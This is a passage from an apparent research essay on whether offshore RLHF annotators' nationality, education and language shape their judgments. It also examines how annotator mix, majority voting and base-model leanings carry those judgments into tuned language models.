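| Philippines | 11% under 25 (13%) | 70% higher education (32%) | 74% (58%) | No figure | 56% (43%) | 57% of Appen staff surveyed often worry about living costs |
| India | Mostly under 35 at iMerit | Mostly graduates at iMerit | Many in smaller cities, some in villages | Small-town staff struggle | Under 40% on CrowdFlower, 2016–17 | $210–550 a month at two companies |
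| Argentina | 71% aged 18–34 | 41% have a degree | No figure | Surveyed in Spanish | 30% | 31% live mainly on data work |
| Brazil | 71% aged 18–34 | 43% have a degree | Over half in large cities | Surveyed in Portuguese | 64% | 34% live mainly on data work |
| Egypt | 74% aged 18–34 | 70–74% have a degree | Mostly Cairo and Alexandria | Surveyed in Arabic | 24% | 75% need platforms to pay their bills |

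"Educated" is the most accurate part of the label, and "young" is accurate nearly everywhere outside the Philippines. Part of the Indian workforce is not urban, many Venezuelan annotators do not speak English, and financial need differs greatly even between neighbouring countries. A developer that hired in all of these places would get annotators more varied in sex, language and circumstances than the label implies, but few would be over 55 or have left school early.

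Most of these surveys cover annotators whose work rarely draws on their own values. The platforms behind the Latin American and Egyptian samples also pay people to boost clients' social media posts, and the Indian reports are largely about robots and vehicles. Wilson and colleagues come closest to identifying the annotators whose values matter. Of their 134 respondents, 120 labelled data but only 33 checked user preferences, the task most like comparing a chatbot's answers. Those 33 were volunteers from one messaging channel, too few to profile a country's preference annotators. If developers choose more fluent and more educated people for such tasks, as Outlier's advertisements suggest, the pool that shapes a model's values may be narrower than the table indicates.

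## Whether country, class and language change a person's judgments

The surveys of offshore annotators suggest that most are young and educated, while their sex, language and income vary more. Whether hiring them broadens or narrows the values in AI training depends on which of these traits affect people's judgments. A graduate in Nairobi might judge a chatbot's answers much as other Kenyans do, so hiring her would add some of Kenya's outlook even though her schooling is unusual there. She might instead judge them as a young graduate in Chicago would, and then her nationality would add little. Or she might resemble neither group closely, because people with the same nationality and education often disagree.

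Researchers have studied this through large surveys, which ask people in many countries about their values, and smaller experiments, which give the same text to different groups and compare their labels. The surveys reach more people and ask about more serious moral questions, but the experiments more closely resemble annotation work.

### How much values differ between countries

Most of the variation in people's values lies within countries. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework. It covers four values that researchers mostly study in relation to work: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, preference for competition over care, and dislike of uncertainty. About 80 per cent of the variation was within countries and 20 per cent between them. Taras and colleagues also cite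 an earlier meta-analysis that put the between-country share at 10 to 30 per cent, and Hofstede's finding that country explained only 4.2 per cent of the variation in answers to his survey.

The estimates differ partly because each data point in the 558 studies is the average for a group of respondents, and averaging hides disagreement within the group. The between-country share of variation among individuals is therefore probably below 20 per cent. Hofstede's figure may be too low, because people answer single survey questions somewhat erratically, which inflates the variation within countries. Ten per cent is a reasonable figure for illustration.

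Suppose researchers score people on individualism and set the total variance at 1, with 0.1 of it between countries and 0.9 within them. The average squared distance between two people chosen at random is twice the variance that can separate them. Two people from the same country differ only through the 0.9, while two people from different countries differ through both parts:

$$\frac{2\,(0.9+0.1)}{2\,(0.9)} = \frac{2.0}{1.8} \approx 1.11$$

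The two foreigners are only 11 per cent further apart than the two compatriots. In general the ratio is 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the between-country share, so a share of 20 per cent would put them 25 per cent further apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a share of 10 per cent also means that a randomly chosen foreigner would be closer to a given person than a randomly chosen compatriot would be about 48 per cent of the time. On one value taken alone, nationality is hardly better than a coin toss as a guide to who shares somebody's view. (Small differences do add up, so answers to a hundred such questions might well reveal where someone comes from, but a comparison between two chatbot answers usually turns on one or two.)

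Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion with different measures. Their three datasets covered about 169,000 people: students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries in the World Values Survey. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected if each country had its own shared culture.

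Annotators can agree at this level and still choose different answers. The woman with the sick father must weigh her autonomy against a close relationship, and people who value both may rank them differently when they can't have both. Conformity also matters, because one of the two answers tells her to start from what she owes her father. The survey result therefore gives some reason to expect national differences on that question, even though it shows broad agreement on most others.

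### Religion and sexual morality

National differences are much larger on some subjects. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel looked for the main ways countries differ in the World Values Survey. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the questions behind their two dimensions include how important God is in respondents' lives, how proud they are of their country, and whether they think abortion or homosexuality can be justified.

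In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. It found that 72 per cent of Americans, 73 per cent of Filipinos and 14 per cent of Kenyans said it should. If everyone else disagreed, two randomly chosen Americans would give different answers 40 per cent of the time, and two Kenyans 24 per cent of the time. An American and a Kenyan would differ 66 per cent of the time, while an American and a Filipino would differ 40 per cent of the time, about as often as two Americans.

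A developer that moved annotation from Ohio to Nairobi could therefore expect a large change in judgments about homosexuality, while moving it to Manila might change little. "Offshore" is too broad a category to predict such changes. The difference also depends on the subject. An offshore pool can judge responses to requests for travel advice much as an American pool would, yet differ sharply on requests for advice about a gay son.

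### Where the Nairobi graduate fits

Because values differ so much within countries, some researchers think class is a better guide to them than nationality. Taras and colleagues recommend thinking about the cultures of professions and social classes instead of the cultures of countries. In Quartz's *Why you shouldn't identify your colleagues with their home country*, Taras says he could make "a pretty accurate prediction" of someone's cultural values from their income, but would probably be wrong if he used their nationality. The article gives the example of a Chinese and an American lawyer, who may be about equally individualistic because their circumstances are similar.

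If that holds for annotators, it supports the view that offshoring brings in a new skew, because graduates in Nairobi, Manila, Bengaluru and Caracas would share an outlook with one another and with American graduates. But the fact that most variation lies within countries doesn't show that they share one. People in one country also differ in temperament, faith, upbringing and personal history, and these differences count as within-country variation whether or not they have anything to do with class. Income might explain a large part of the 80 per cent or hardly any of it.

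Schooling and wealth probably have some effect on a person's judgments. Taras and colleagues review theories that wealth makes people less dependent on their group and therefore more individualistic, and that education makes them less accepting of unequal power. Hofstede found that his measures correlated with age, sex and occupational rank, but such correlations can be real and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

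Schooling would need an enormous effect to outweigh nationality on a subject where countries differ as much as Kenya and the United States do over homosexuality. In Kenya, 14 per cent of people say that society should accept it, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. If Kenyan graduates were twice as likely as Kenyans in general to say so, their figure would be 28 per cent, still 44 points below the American one. On such questions a graduate in Nairobi is probably much closer to other Kenyans than to a graduate in Chicago, but on individualism at work, where countries differ less, she could easily be closer to the Chicago graduate.

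### Judging in English

The language of a task could also make annotators from different countries appear more alike than they are. In a 2005 study, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing compared students in many countries who answered the same questionnaire in either English or their own language. Differences between countries were smaller among those who answered in English. This may be because people adjust towards what they regard as English-speaking norms when they use English, or because they avoid the ends of a rating scale when they are less sure of the wording.

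The two explanations have different implications for RLHF. An annotator choosing between two answers has no middle option, so caution about extreme ratings would matter less. But if she adjusts to English-speaking norms, she may pick a more American answer than she would have picked in Swahili or Tagalog. The developer would then lose some of the variety it hoped to get from hiring in another country because it had her work in English.

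Reading a moral dilemma in a foreign language can also change people's judgments. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five others. About a fifth of those who read the dilemma in their native language said they would, compared with about a third of those who read it in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that a foreign language arouses less emotion. Later meta-analyses have generally confirmed a modest effect in dilemmas this emotionally charged.

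It is unclear how far this applies to annotators. Most people in these experiments had learned the foreign language in a classroom, whereas many Kenyan graduates have used English at school since childhood. Chatbot requests also rarely involve decisions about killing someone. An annotator reading in English about a daughter and her sick father might feel the pull of family duty less, but she might equally feel less of the daughter's frustration, so any effect could go either way.

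People may also fail to understand what they are judging. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language comments and let them answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this answer about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in the Indian group and 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The study admitted only people who described their English as highly proficient, but it seems unlikely that Nigerians and Ghanaians understood comments from English-language websites better than Americans did. Some were probably more reluctant to admit confusion, or didn't notice that they had missed something.

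Annotators in two countries can label the same material differently without having different values. Harvey and colleagues list annotators' identity and the subjectivity of a task as sources of trouble in annotation, alongside error, ambiguity and tasks that are impossible to do properly. If a Filipino annotator marks an American joke as harmless because she didn't recognise an insult, her label reflects her vocabulary, not Filipino morality. The developer could find this out by asking her to explain her choice, but not from the label alone.

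### The same comments in 21 countries

The D3CODE data provide the best available test of whether country changes judgments about offensive language. Davani and colleagues chose 4,554 online comments from two public collections. Half were comments whose toxicity earlier annotators had tended to disagree about, 40 per cent mentioned a group defined by gender, sexuality or religion, and the rest expressed moral sentiments. At least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment on a five-point scale, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive".

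The researchers avoided some of the usual filters but still required good English. In each region they aimed for at least 15 per cent of participants to be 50 or older, and they limited men and women to 60 per cent each. The study included only one of the four main offshore countries, India, but it also covered Nigeria, Ghana, Egypt, Brazil and Argentina.

Regions clearly differed on average. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, analysed the same ratings, scored from zero upwards, and found averages of 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of Asian countries including China. Of the 28 possible pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Accounting for age, sex or self-reported social status hardly changed the result. (The analysis didn't account for education.)

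Ratings from Sub-Saharan Africans and the Indian group did not differ significantly, and neither did those from Western Europeans and North Americans. A developer that added Indian annotators to a Nigerian pool therefore wouldn't change the pool's average severity much. Chinese participants gave unusually low ratings, below 0.6 on average, but more than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50, so their age or the way the survey company recruited them may partly explain this.

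However, individuals differed far more than countries did. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9 per cent and region for 0.7 per cent. The rest presumably comes from the comments themselves and from particular people's reactions to particular comments. Country and region together make up about 8 per cent of the variation between people, close to the 10 per cent in the earlier calculation.

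Agreement among annotators shows the same pattern. Davani and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Region | Agreement with people in the same region | Agreement with people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 |

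Sub-Saharan Africans agreed with one another somewhat more than with outsiders, but Indians agreed with one another no more than with everyone else. All of these agreement figures are very low, partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately chose comments that people had disputed before. The study therefore probably exaggerates how much individuals disagree about ordinary comments. But an annotator's values matter most on contested comments, so this selection makes the data more relevant to value inputs.

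Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language and half relied on their own idea of it. This was a small test of whether a developer's rules override annotators' values. Regional differences were weaker with the definition but did not disappear. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it. The definition was a single sentence, much shorter than the guidelines annotators normally get, so a longer rulebook might remove more of the difference. But the result is evidence against the idea that any written standard is enough to make annotators interchangeable.

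Davani and colleagues also asked participants about their moral concerns. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings, by 0.14 for each point on a five-point measure. For concern with purity, the increase was 0.05. This suggests that people's values affect their labels even when nationality is held constant. The country averages for these concerns had no statistically significant effect, which the researchers take as evidence that individual values matter more. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimated effect of the country average for concern about harm was 0.27, nearly twice the individual one, and an analysis of 21 countries can easily miss an effect of that size.

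### Why a real group difference says little about one person

Region hardly matters to any one annotator's ratings, yet 25 out of 28 pairs of regions differ, because averaging over many people cancels out individual quirks. On a rough calculation from the figures above, individual annotators' average ratings have a standard deviation of just under 0.9, more than twice the gap of 0.39 between the highest and lowest regions. If a developer picked one annotator from the Arab countries and one from the Asian group that includes China, the first would give the higher average rating only about 62 per cent of the time. If it picked a hundred from each, the Arab annotators' combined average would be higher almost every time.

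Inferring a person's views from her group's average is called the ecological fallacy. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the make-up of an annotator pool doesn't matter because traits predict little about individuals. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so differences in leaning too small to detect in one annotator can affect what it learns.

Which individuals a developer hires can matter nearly as much as where it hires them. On the same rough figures, the average ratings of two 20-person pools from one region would typically differ by about 0.28, which is about 70 per cent of the gap between the highest and lowest regions. Real datasets can depend on this few people, as Anthropic's did in 2022. A developer that compared 20 Kenyan annotators with 20 Filipino ones could easily mistake differences between the individuals for a difference between the countries.

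### Traits that don't predict labels

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing an annotator's age, gender, race and education helps predict their labels. The researchers combined five datasets, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, who rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a chatbot's side of a conversation was safe. The safety ratings came from DICES, a Google dataset in which about a hundred people each judged 350 conversations. The researchers then trained a language model to predict individual labels from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's traits, or from the text plus a number that identified the annotator.

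Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits slightly improved a model's predictions of an annotator's labels if it had been trained on some of her other labels, though her ID number helped much more. Traits made almost no difference for annotators who weren't in the training data. The traits had helped mainly where an annotator's combination was unique, so the model could use "a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" like a name to learn one person's habits, and it learned very little about groups.

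Age and education added nearly nothing here, which is a problem both for people who expect a skew because annotators are young graduates and for people who expect offshoring to broaden judgment through demographic variety. But the researchers didn't test country, and their categories for race suggest that they had mainly American annotators in mind. A typical American without a degree still finished secondary school, so a comparison between Kenyan graduates and Kenyans who left school at twelve could turn out differently.

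The study also does not rule out differences in group averages. A trait can shift a group's average by a quarter of a standard deviation and still be nearly useless for predicting what one member will say, as the regional figures illustrate. The study's more important result may be that the identifying numbers predicted judgments so well. They could only do so if annotators judge consistently over time, so much of the disagreement among annotators reflects stable personal leanings rather than carelessness.

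*Who and What?* (2026) examined annotators' characteristics together with the language of the texts they labelled. It concluded that variation in labels may owe more to individual differences on certain items than to annotators' characteristics or the items alone. For example, an annotator may be unusually lenient about swearing and unusually strict about insults to religion, but look ordinary when the two are averaged. A developer should therefore learn more from testing applicants on the type of material they will judge than from asking for their age and degree.

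### Comparing chatbot answers and stories

Evidence about offensive comments may not apply to the comparisons used in RLHF. Offensive comments contain insults, while two chatbot answers may differ only in tone. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, looks better suited to the question because its 1,500 annotators talked with 21 models about subjects on which values often conflict. However, according to *Cultivating Pluralism*, only one annotator judged each request. If a British and an Indian participant preferred different kinds of answers, they could have wanted different things or just asked about different subjects.

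*Cultivating Pluralism* avoids this problem in its five-country survey because respondents in every country chose among the same sets of answers. In the dataset that followed, Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 requests, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Researchers can use it to separate differences between people from differences between requests, which earlier preference datasets hardly allowed.

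Some apparent agreement between countries may also arise because the answers give annotators too little to disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism* found that when models produced four answers to an everyday request in the usual way, the set contained an answer reflecting traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. If both answers to the woman with the sick father had told her to follow her career, the annotator in Nairobi could not have expressed a preference for family duty, and her choice would have looked just like one from Chicago.

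A small recent study, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026), gave identical items to a group of annotators in India and another in Nigeria, both countries that supply offshore annotation labour. Each group judged which of two short stories was closer to a third. Across 100 sets of stories, the groups agreed 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Agreement fell to about 75 per cent for the most ambiguous kinds of set, such as those in which three different models had written the stories.

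At least for this task, a developer could hire in either country and get much the same labels. The study doesn't show whether two Indians would have agreed more often than an Indian and a Nigerian did, so nationality could still explain some of the remaining 14 per cent. It is also weak evidence about values, since a person can recognise that two stories have the same plot whatever she thinks of the characters' behaviour.

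Judgments about hate speech vary more. The 2024 dataset CREHate contains labels for the same English-language posts from people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The majority labels from all five countries matched for 56 per cent of posts, and the two countries furthest apart disagreed on 26 per cent. Some of this disagreement is chance, because replacing one member of a small national panel can easily change its majority label on a borderline post. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to different interpretations of sarcasm and to annotators' own views on divisive topics, and only the second is clearly a matter of values.

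### Which traits matter for which tasks

Country matters most when the right answer depends on local law, language or custom. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,448 prompts that pair harmless questions with harmless pictures from six Asian countries. One is about whether to give someone a clock, which is taboo in Chinese-speaking cultures because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Another is about packing an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most places but can break the law in Singapore, Taiwan and India.

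As with "madoadoa", local knowledge matters here and schooling hardly does. An Indian annotator might miss the problem with the clock, so "Asian" is as poor a category as "offshore". The case for hiring abroad is strongest for this kind of task, provided that the developer sends each question to people from the place it concerns.

When an insult targets a particular group, belonging to that group can affect a person's judgment more than nationality does. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own race. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier studies found the clearest effects where the annotator's identity matched the subject, as when gay and transgender people judged homophobic content. In the D3CODE data, annotators from different regions disagreed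 more about comments that mentioned gender, sexuality or religion than about other comments.

A developer that wants good labels on anti-Muslim abuse should therefore check whether its annotators include Muslims, which a count of nationalities won't show. The relevant groups also differ by country. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine caste, which may well affect how an Indian annotator reads an insult. They also say they left out sexual orientation because it was too sensitive to ask about. Developers face the same difficulty, since a question that is routine in Chicago could put an annotator in Nairobi at risk.

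Even people chosen for their local knowledge can disagree. In *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), panels of three people in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled YouTube comments from their own countries by whether and how they referred to gender. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. For nearly a fifth of the Nigerian comments about gender, no two panel members agreed on whether the comment was negative, positive or neutral. One example was "man must hustle", which some people read as a plain description and others as a stereotype.

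Each panel judged different comments, so these figures don't show that Nigerians disagree with one another more than Kenyans do. The Nigerian comments may have been harder, or one panel member may have had unusual views. But the figures are still a reason not to hire one Nigerian to supply "the Nigerian view". Koch and colleagues kept all three labels for each comment, so others can study the disagreement.

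None of the traits usually attributed to offshore annotators has a well-established effect on how people judge everyday chatbot requests. The five-country survey found little difference between nationalities, and the study of individual labels found little connection with age or education. For these requests, a pool of young graduates may do no great harm if it is large enough to capture how much individuals disagree.

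Judgments are most likely to differ widely between countries on questions about sex, religion and family, where researchers also have the least evidence from actual annotation. The survey results suggest that Kenyan annotators would judge some of these questions very differently from American ones, even if all the Kenyans had degrees. Education and age could still shift the balance of opinion within Kenya, perhaps enough to change which answer wins when people are closely divided. In the case of the woman with the sick father, a developer has good reason to hire in more than one country, but no grounds for assuming that the graduates it hires there will answer as their neighbours would.

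## Whether annotators' judgments shape the finished model

Kenyan and American annotators would probably judge some questions about sex, religion and family differently. This affects a model's users only if training carries the difference into the model's answers. It might not, because developers combine labels, discard some, and use the rest to adjust a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text.

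### How the mix of annotators can reverse a preference

Suppose a developer hires from two groups. Asked about family duty, 80 per cent of group 1 prefer answer A, but only 30 per cent of group 2 do. If group 1 makes up 70 per cent of the pool, the share choosing A is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

The reward gap that best fits these choices is ln(0.65/0.35), or about +0.62 in A's favour. If group 1 makes up only 30 per cent of the pool, A's share falls to 45 per cent and the gap becomes about −0.20. The reward model then scores B above A, although no annotator has changed her mind and the instructions are the same. The pool's choices split evenly when group 1 makes up 40 per cent of it, so a small change in recruitment near that point can reverse the result. A change from 90 to 60 per cent would only weaken the preference for A.

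The reward model must then influence the language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the result that this last step of RLHF aims at:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

*x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r* is its reward. The formula multiplies each answer's probability before tuning by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. With two answers, A and B, tuning multiplies the odds of A against B by *e* raised to the product of β and the reward gap. The table shows how often the tuned model would choose A.

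| Starting model | β | Pool 70% group 1 | Pool 30% group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally likely | 1 | 65% | 45% |
| A and B equally likely | 5 | 96% | 27% |
| A nine times as likely as B | 1 | 94% | 88% |
| A nine times as likely as B | 5 | over 99% | 77% |

Training a model strongly towards annotators' preferences can make it almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of them preferred. But if the model strongly favoured one answer before this training, it may still usually give that answer even when most annotators prefer another.

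### What happens to a minority's labels

Majority voting can hide a small group's preferences almost completely. Suppose eleven annotators judge each comparison of this kind and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. If they all come from group 1, the majority will choose A about 99 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the pool comes from group 2, individual support for A falls from 80 to 75 per cent, but the majority still chooses A about 97 per cent of the time. Adding a few Kenyans to an American pool may therefore barely change the labels if the developer takes majority votes.

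Near the tipping point, voting instead makes the choice of pool matter more. The two pools in the table, which split 65 and 45 per cent for A, would produce majorities for A about 85 and 37 per cent of the time.

Agreement checks can also change who remains in the pool. According to Coyne, developers must decide whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected responses. In the pool where group 1 makes up 70 per cent, its members match the majority view on this question 80 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for members of group 2. If the developer dismissed half of group 2 for disagreeing, support for A would rise from 65 to 71 per cent.

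Developers filter comparisons as well as annotators. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's 2022 project dropped comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest available preference, and that Meta dropped pairs of similar responses for Llama 3. Anthropic's rule gives more influence to people with firm views. If devout annotators feel strongly about family duty and secular ones are mostly indifferent, the devout will supply a disproportionate share of the data.

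### Values the model already has

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has leanings before it learns from any annotator. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every word in its vocabulary. Compared with each other, the Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer trained a model of each kind on the same human preference data, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

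This is uncomfortably close to the choice facing the woman with the sick father. The same annotators in Nairobi, making the same comparisons, might produce a reward model that leans towards her career or one that leans towards her family, depending on which base the developer chose. (Scores for single words are admittedly some way from judgments about a page of advice.)

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank early in training and then leveled off. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two with that much data. By this standard, the 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2 could well have outweighed the starting model's leanings, while a few thousand from one Kenyan office probably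 could not have. The threshold is a rough guide at best, because the experiments covered only small models and two broad kinds of value.

### Opinions before and after tuning

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched those of 60 American groups, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had no tuning on human feedback, matched people earning under $30,000 a year a little better than people earning $100,000 or more (0.801 against 0.777). Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, matched the higher earners better (0.708 against 0.692). OpenAI's tuned models also matched liberals and well-educated people more closely than they matched other groups.

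These differences are small, and the tuned model was a worse match for both rich and poor. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, whereas people in every group disagree among themselves. Training that optimises strongly for high rewards could produce this concentration.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the favoured groups resembled InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young graduates. But they warned against inferring that the annotators caused the change, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. AI21's tuned model kept much the same profile as the untuned ones, so human feedback does not always produce this shift. A survey of Americans also can't show whether a model has moved towards the opinions of people in Manila.

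Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested language models on 245 questions that pollsters had asked in seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans. After tuning, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. It already agreed with Americans more than with Jordanians or Chinese respondents, and those gaps grew after tuning, from 0.3 to 4.5 points and from 1.4 to 3.1 points respectively. Its agreement with Americans relative to Germans and Australians hardly changed. The three other tuned models showed similar trends.

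Only Llama 2's tuning used human comparisons. The other three models learned from GPT-4's judgments and still moved towards American opinion. The shift can therefore happen without human annotators at that stage, though GPT-4 had learned from human comparisons.

Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which a reward model's preferences did not carry over to the finished model. They gave the reward model for Starling, one of the four tuned models, 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated closely (0.93) with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. The finished Starling model instead ranked countries much like other models built on the same base. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions hardly came up during tuning, so the reward model could not influence the answers. Similarly, a Kenyan annotator's opinion of Uganda could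 affect a reward model without affecting the finished model.

Not every reward model favours the educated. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents and found that they best matched Southerners with less formal education. The ranking of American groups by how closely they matched was fairly similar across the seven models, though less so for education than for income or age.

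Some of these results may come from models answering almost at random. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models often do this on survey questions once researchers allow for the order of the options. Random answers look most like those of whichever group is most evenly divided, so a model could seem to share the views of poor Southerners without leaning in any direction. This is a serious problem for the results on untuned models and possibly for Elle's, but not for text-davinci-003, whose answers were far from random.

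### Changing the mix on purpose

Comparisons of finished models can't isolate the effect of annotators, because developers change many things at once. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest controlled test of the two-group example. They took American survey questions that the majorities of two groups answered differently: 200 comparing groups by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. They paraphrased some of the questions and built training sets in which one group's answer appeared from 0 to 100 per cent of the time, in steps of 10. They trained three base models on these sets, using five combinations of common methods.

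On questions that the training covered, all five combinations exaggerated the imbalance. If 70 per cent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model typically gave that answer more than 70 per cent of the time. On questions that the training didn't cover, the models' answers shifted in the same direction but by less, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the examples. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering, but their answers still followed the mix of training examples.

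This is good evidence that the mix can matter, for education as well as politics. It is weaker evidence about real annotator pools, because every example expressed a clear opinion and each group always gave its majority's answer. If 55 per cent of graduates hold a view, all the graduates in this experiment hold it. Real labels would be messier, so the effect would presumably be smaller.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used more ordinary data and found much less movement. It tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 11 topics during training. Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before it learns from any comparisons. After one Llama model trained on real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After it trained on machine-written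 examples instead, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

Two popular sets of comparisons, including the one Anthropic released from its American annotators, then changed the models' positions far less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in such data usually take similar positions and differ mainly in length, tone or style. They describe this as "minimal to no value drift", which is a bit too strong, because with one of the datasets, two of the three training methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points.

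To test whether clearer contrasts would have more effect, Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, then raised support on immigration by 53 points. The standard RLHF algorithm still barely changed that support, apparently because the algorithm penalises differences from the starting model. A smaller penalty allowed larger changes.

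Liu's and Bhatia's results are easy to reconcile. Annotators can pass on a view only if the answers they compare differ on it, and *Cultivating Pluralism* found that the answers often don't. The training method must also allow the model's answers to change. Annotators may therefore have more influence when they write answers than when they choose between them. According to Chalkidis, Meta asked annotators to write example answers for Llama 2 and to edit the better of two answers for Llama 3. An annotator editing the reply to the woman with the sick father could add a sentence about duty that neither answer contained.

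### Why models lean towards educated Western opinion

When their answers are compared with polling data, the tuned models are closer to Americans than to Nigerians or Jordanians. If offshore annotators' values passed into models intact, some models should resemble graduates in Nairobi or Manila on religion and sexual morality. The polling comparison is only moderate evidence against a large offshore influence, because outsiders don't know how many offshore annotators worked on most of these models, and the seven countries in Ryan's comparison include none of the four where the best-known offshore workforces live.

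The developers' guidelines may determine the result. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers can influence feedback by writing the guidelines, even if they never judge an answer. In at least 13 of the papers they reviewed, the authors themselves did tasks such as writing principles or prompts. This would explain why the American lean appears during tuning, and also why models tuned with GPT-4's judgments share it, if GPT-4 had already learned OpenAI's rules.

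Another explanation is the text that models are trained on before tuning, much of which is in English and comes from richer countries. This fits the finding that models built on the same base rank countries alike. The untuned models looked less American than the tuned ones, but that is poor evidence against this explanation. If untuned models answer polls nearly at random, they would look less American whatever text they were trained on, and tuning might bring out a lean that was already there.

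Alternatively, annotators' values may pass into the model and look Western because graduates in different countries share them. This is plausible for a pool of Americans and Filipinos, whose publics have similar views on homosexuality, for example, but much less plausible for Kenyans, who are far less accepting of it. If annotators' values do pass into the model, one tuned mainly by Kenyans, with no rule on homosexuality, should give noticeably less accepting answers about it.

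The guidelines and example answers seem the most likely main cause of the change during tuning, because they affect every annotator and supervised fine-tuning changes models so much. But none of these studies separates their effect from that of the annotators' own views. A developer could test this by giving the same prompts, answers and rules to a Kenyan pool and an American pool, training a copy of the same model on each pool's judgments, and comparing the two copies on questions where Kenyans and Americans disagree.

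### The argument over "delve"

The best-known claim that African annotators influenced chatbots concerns vocabulary. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that the word "delve" had made him suspect that ChatGPT had written an email to him. Many Nigerians replied that they used the word all the time. Later that month Alex Hern argued in a *Guardian* newsletter that the models might have learned the word from their annotators, because AI companies hired cheap labour in Africa to judge outputs and "delve" is common in Nigerian business English.

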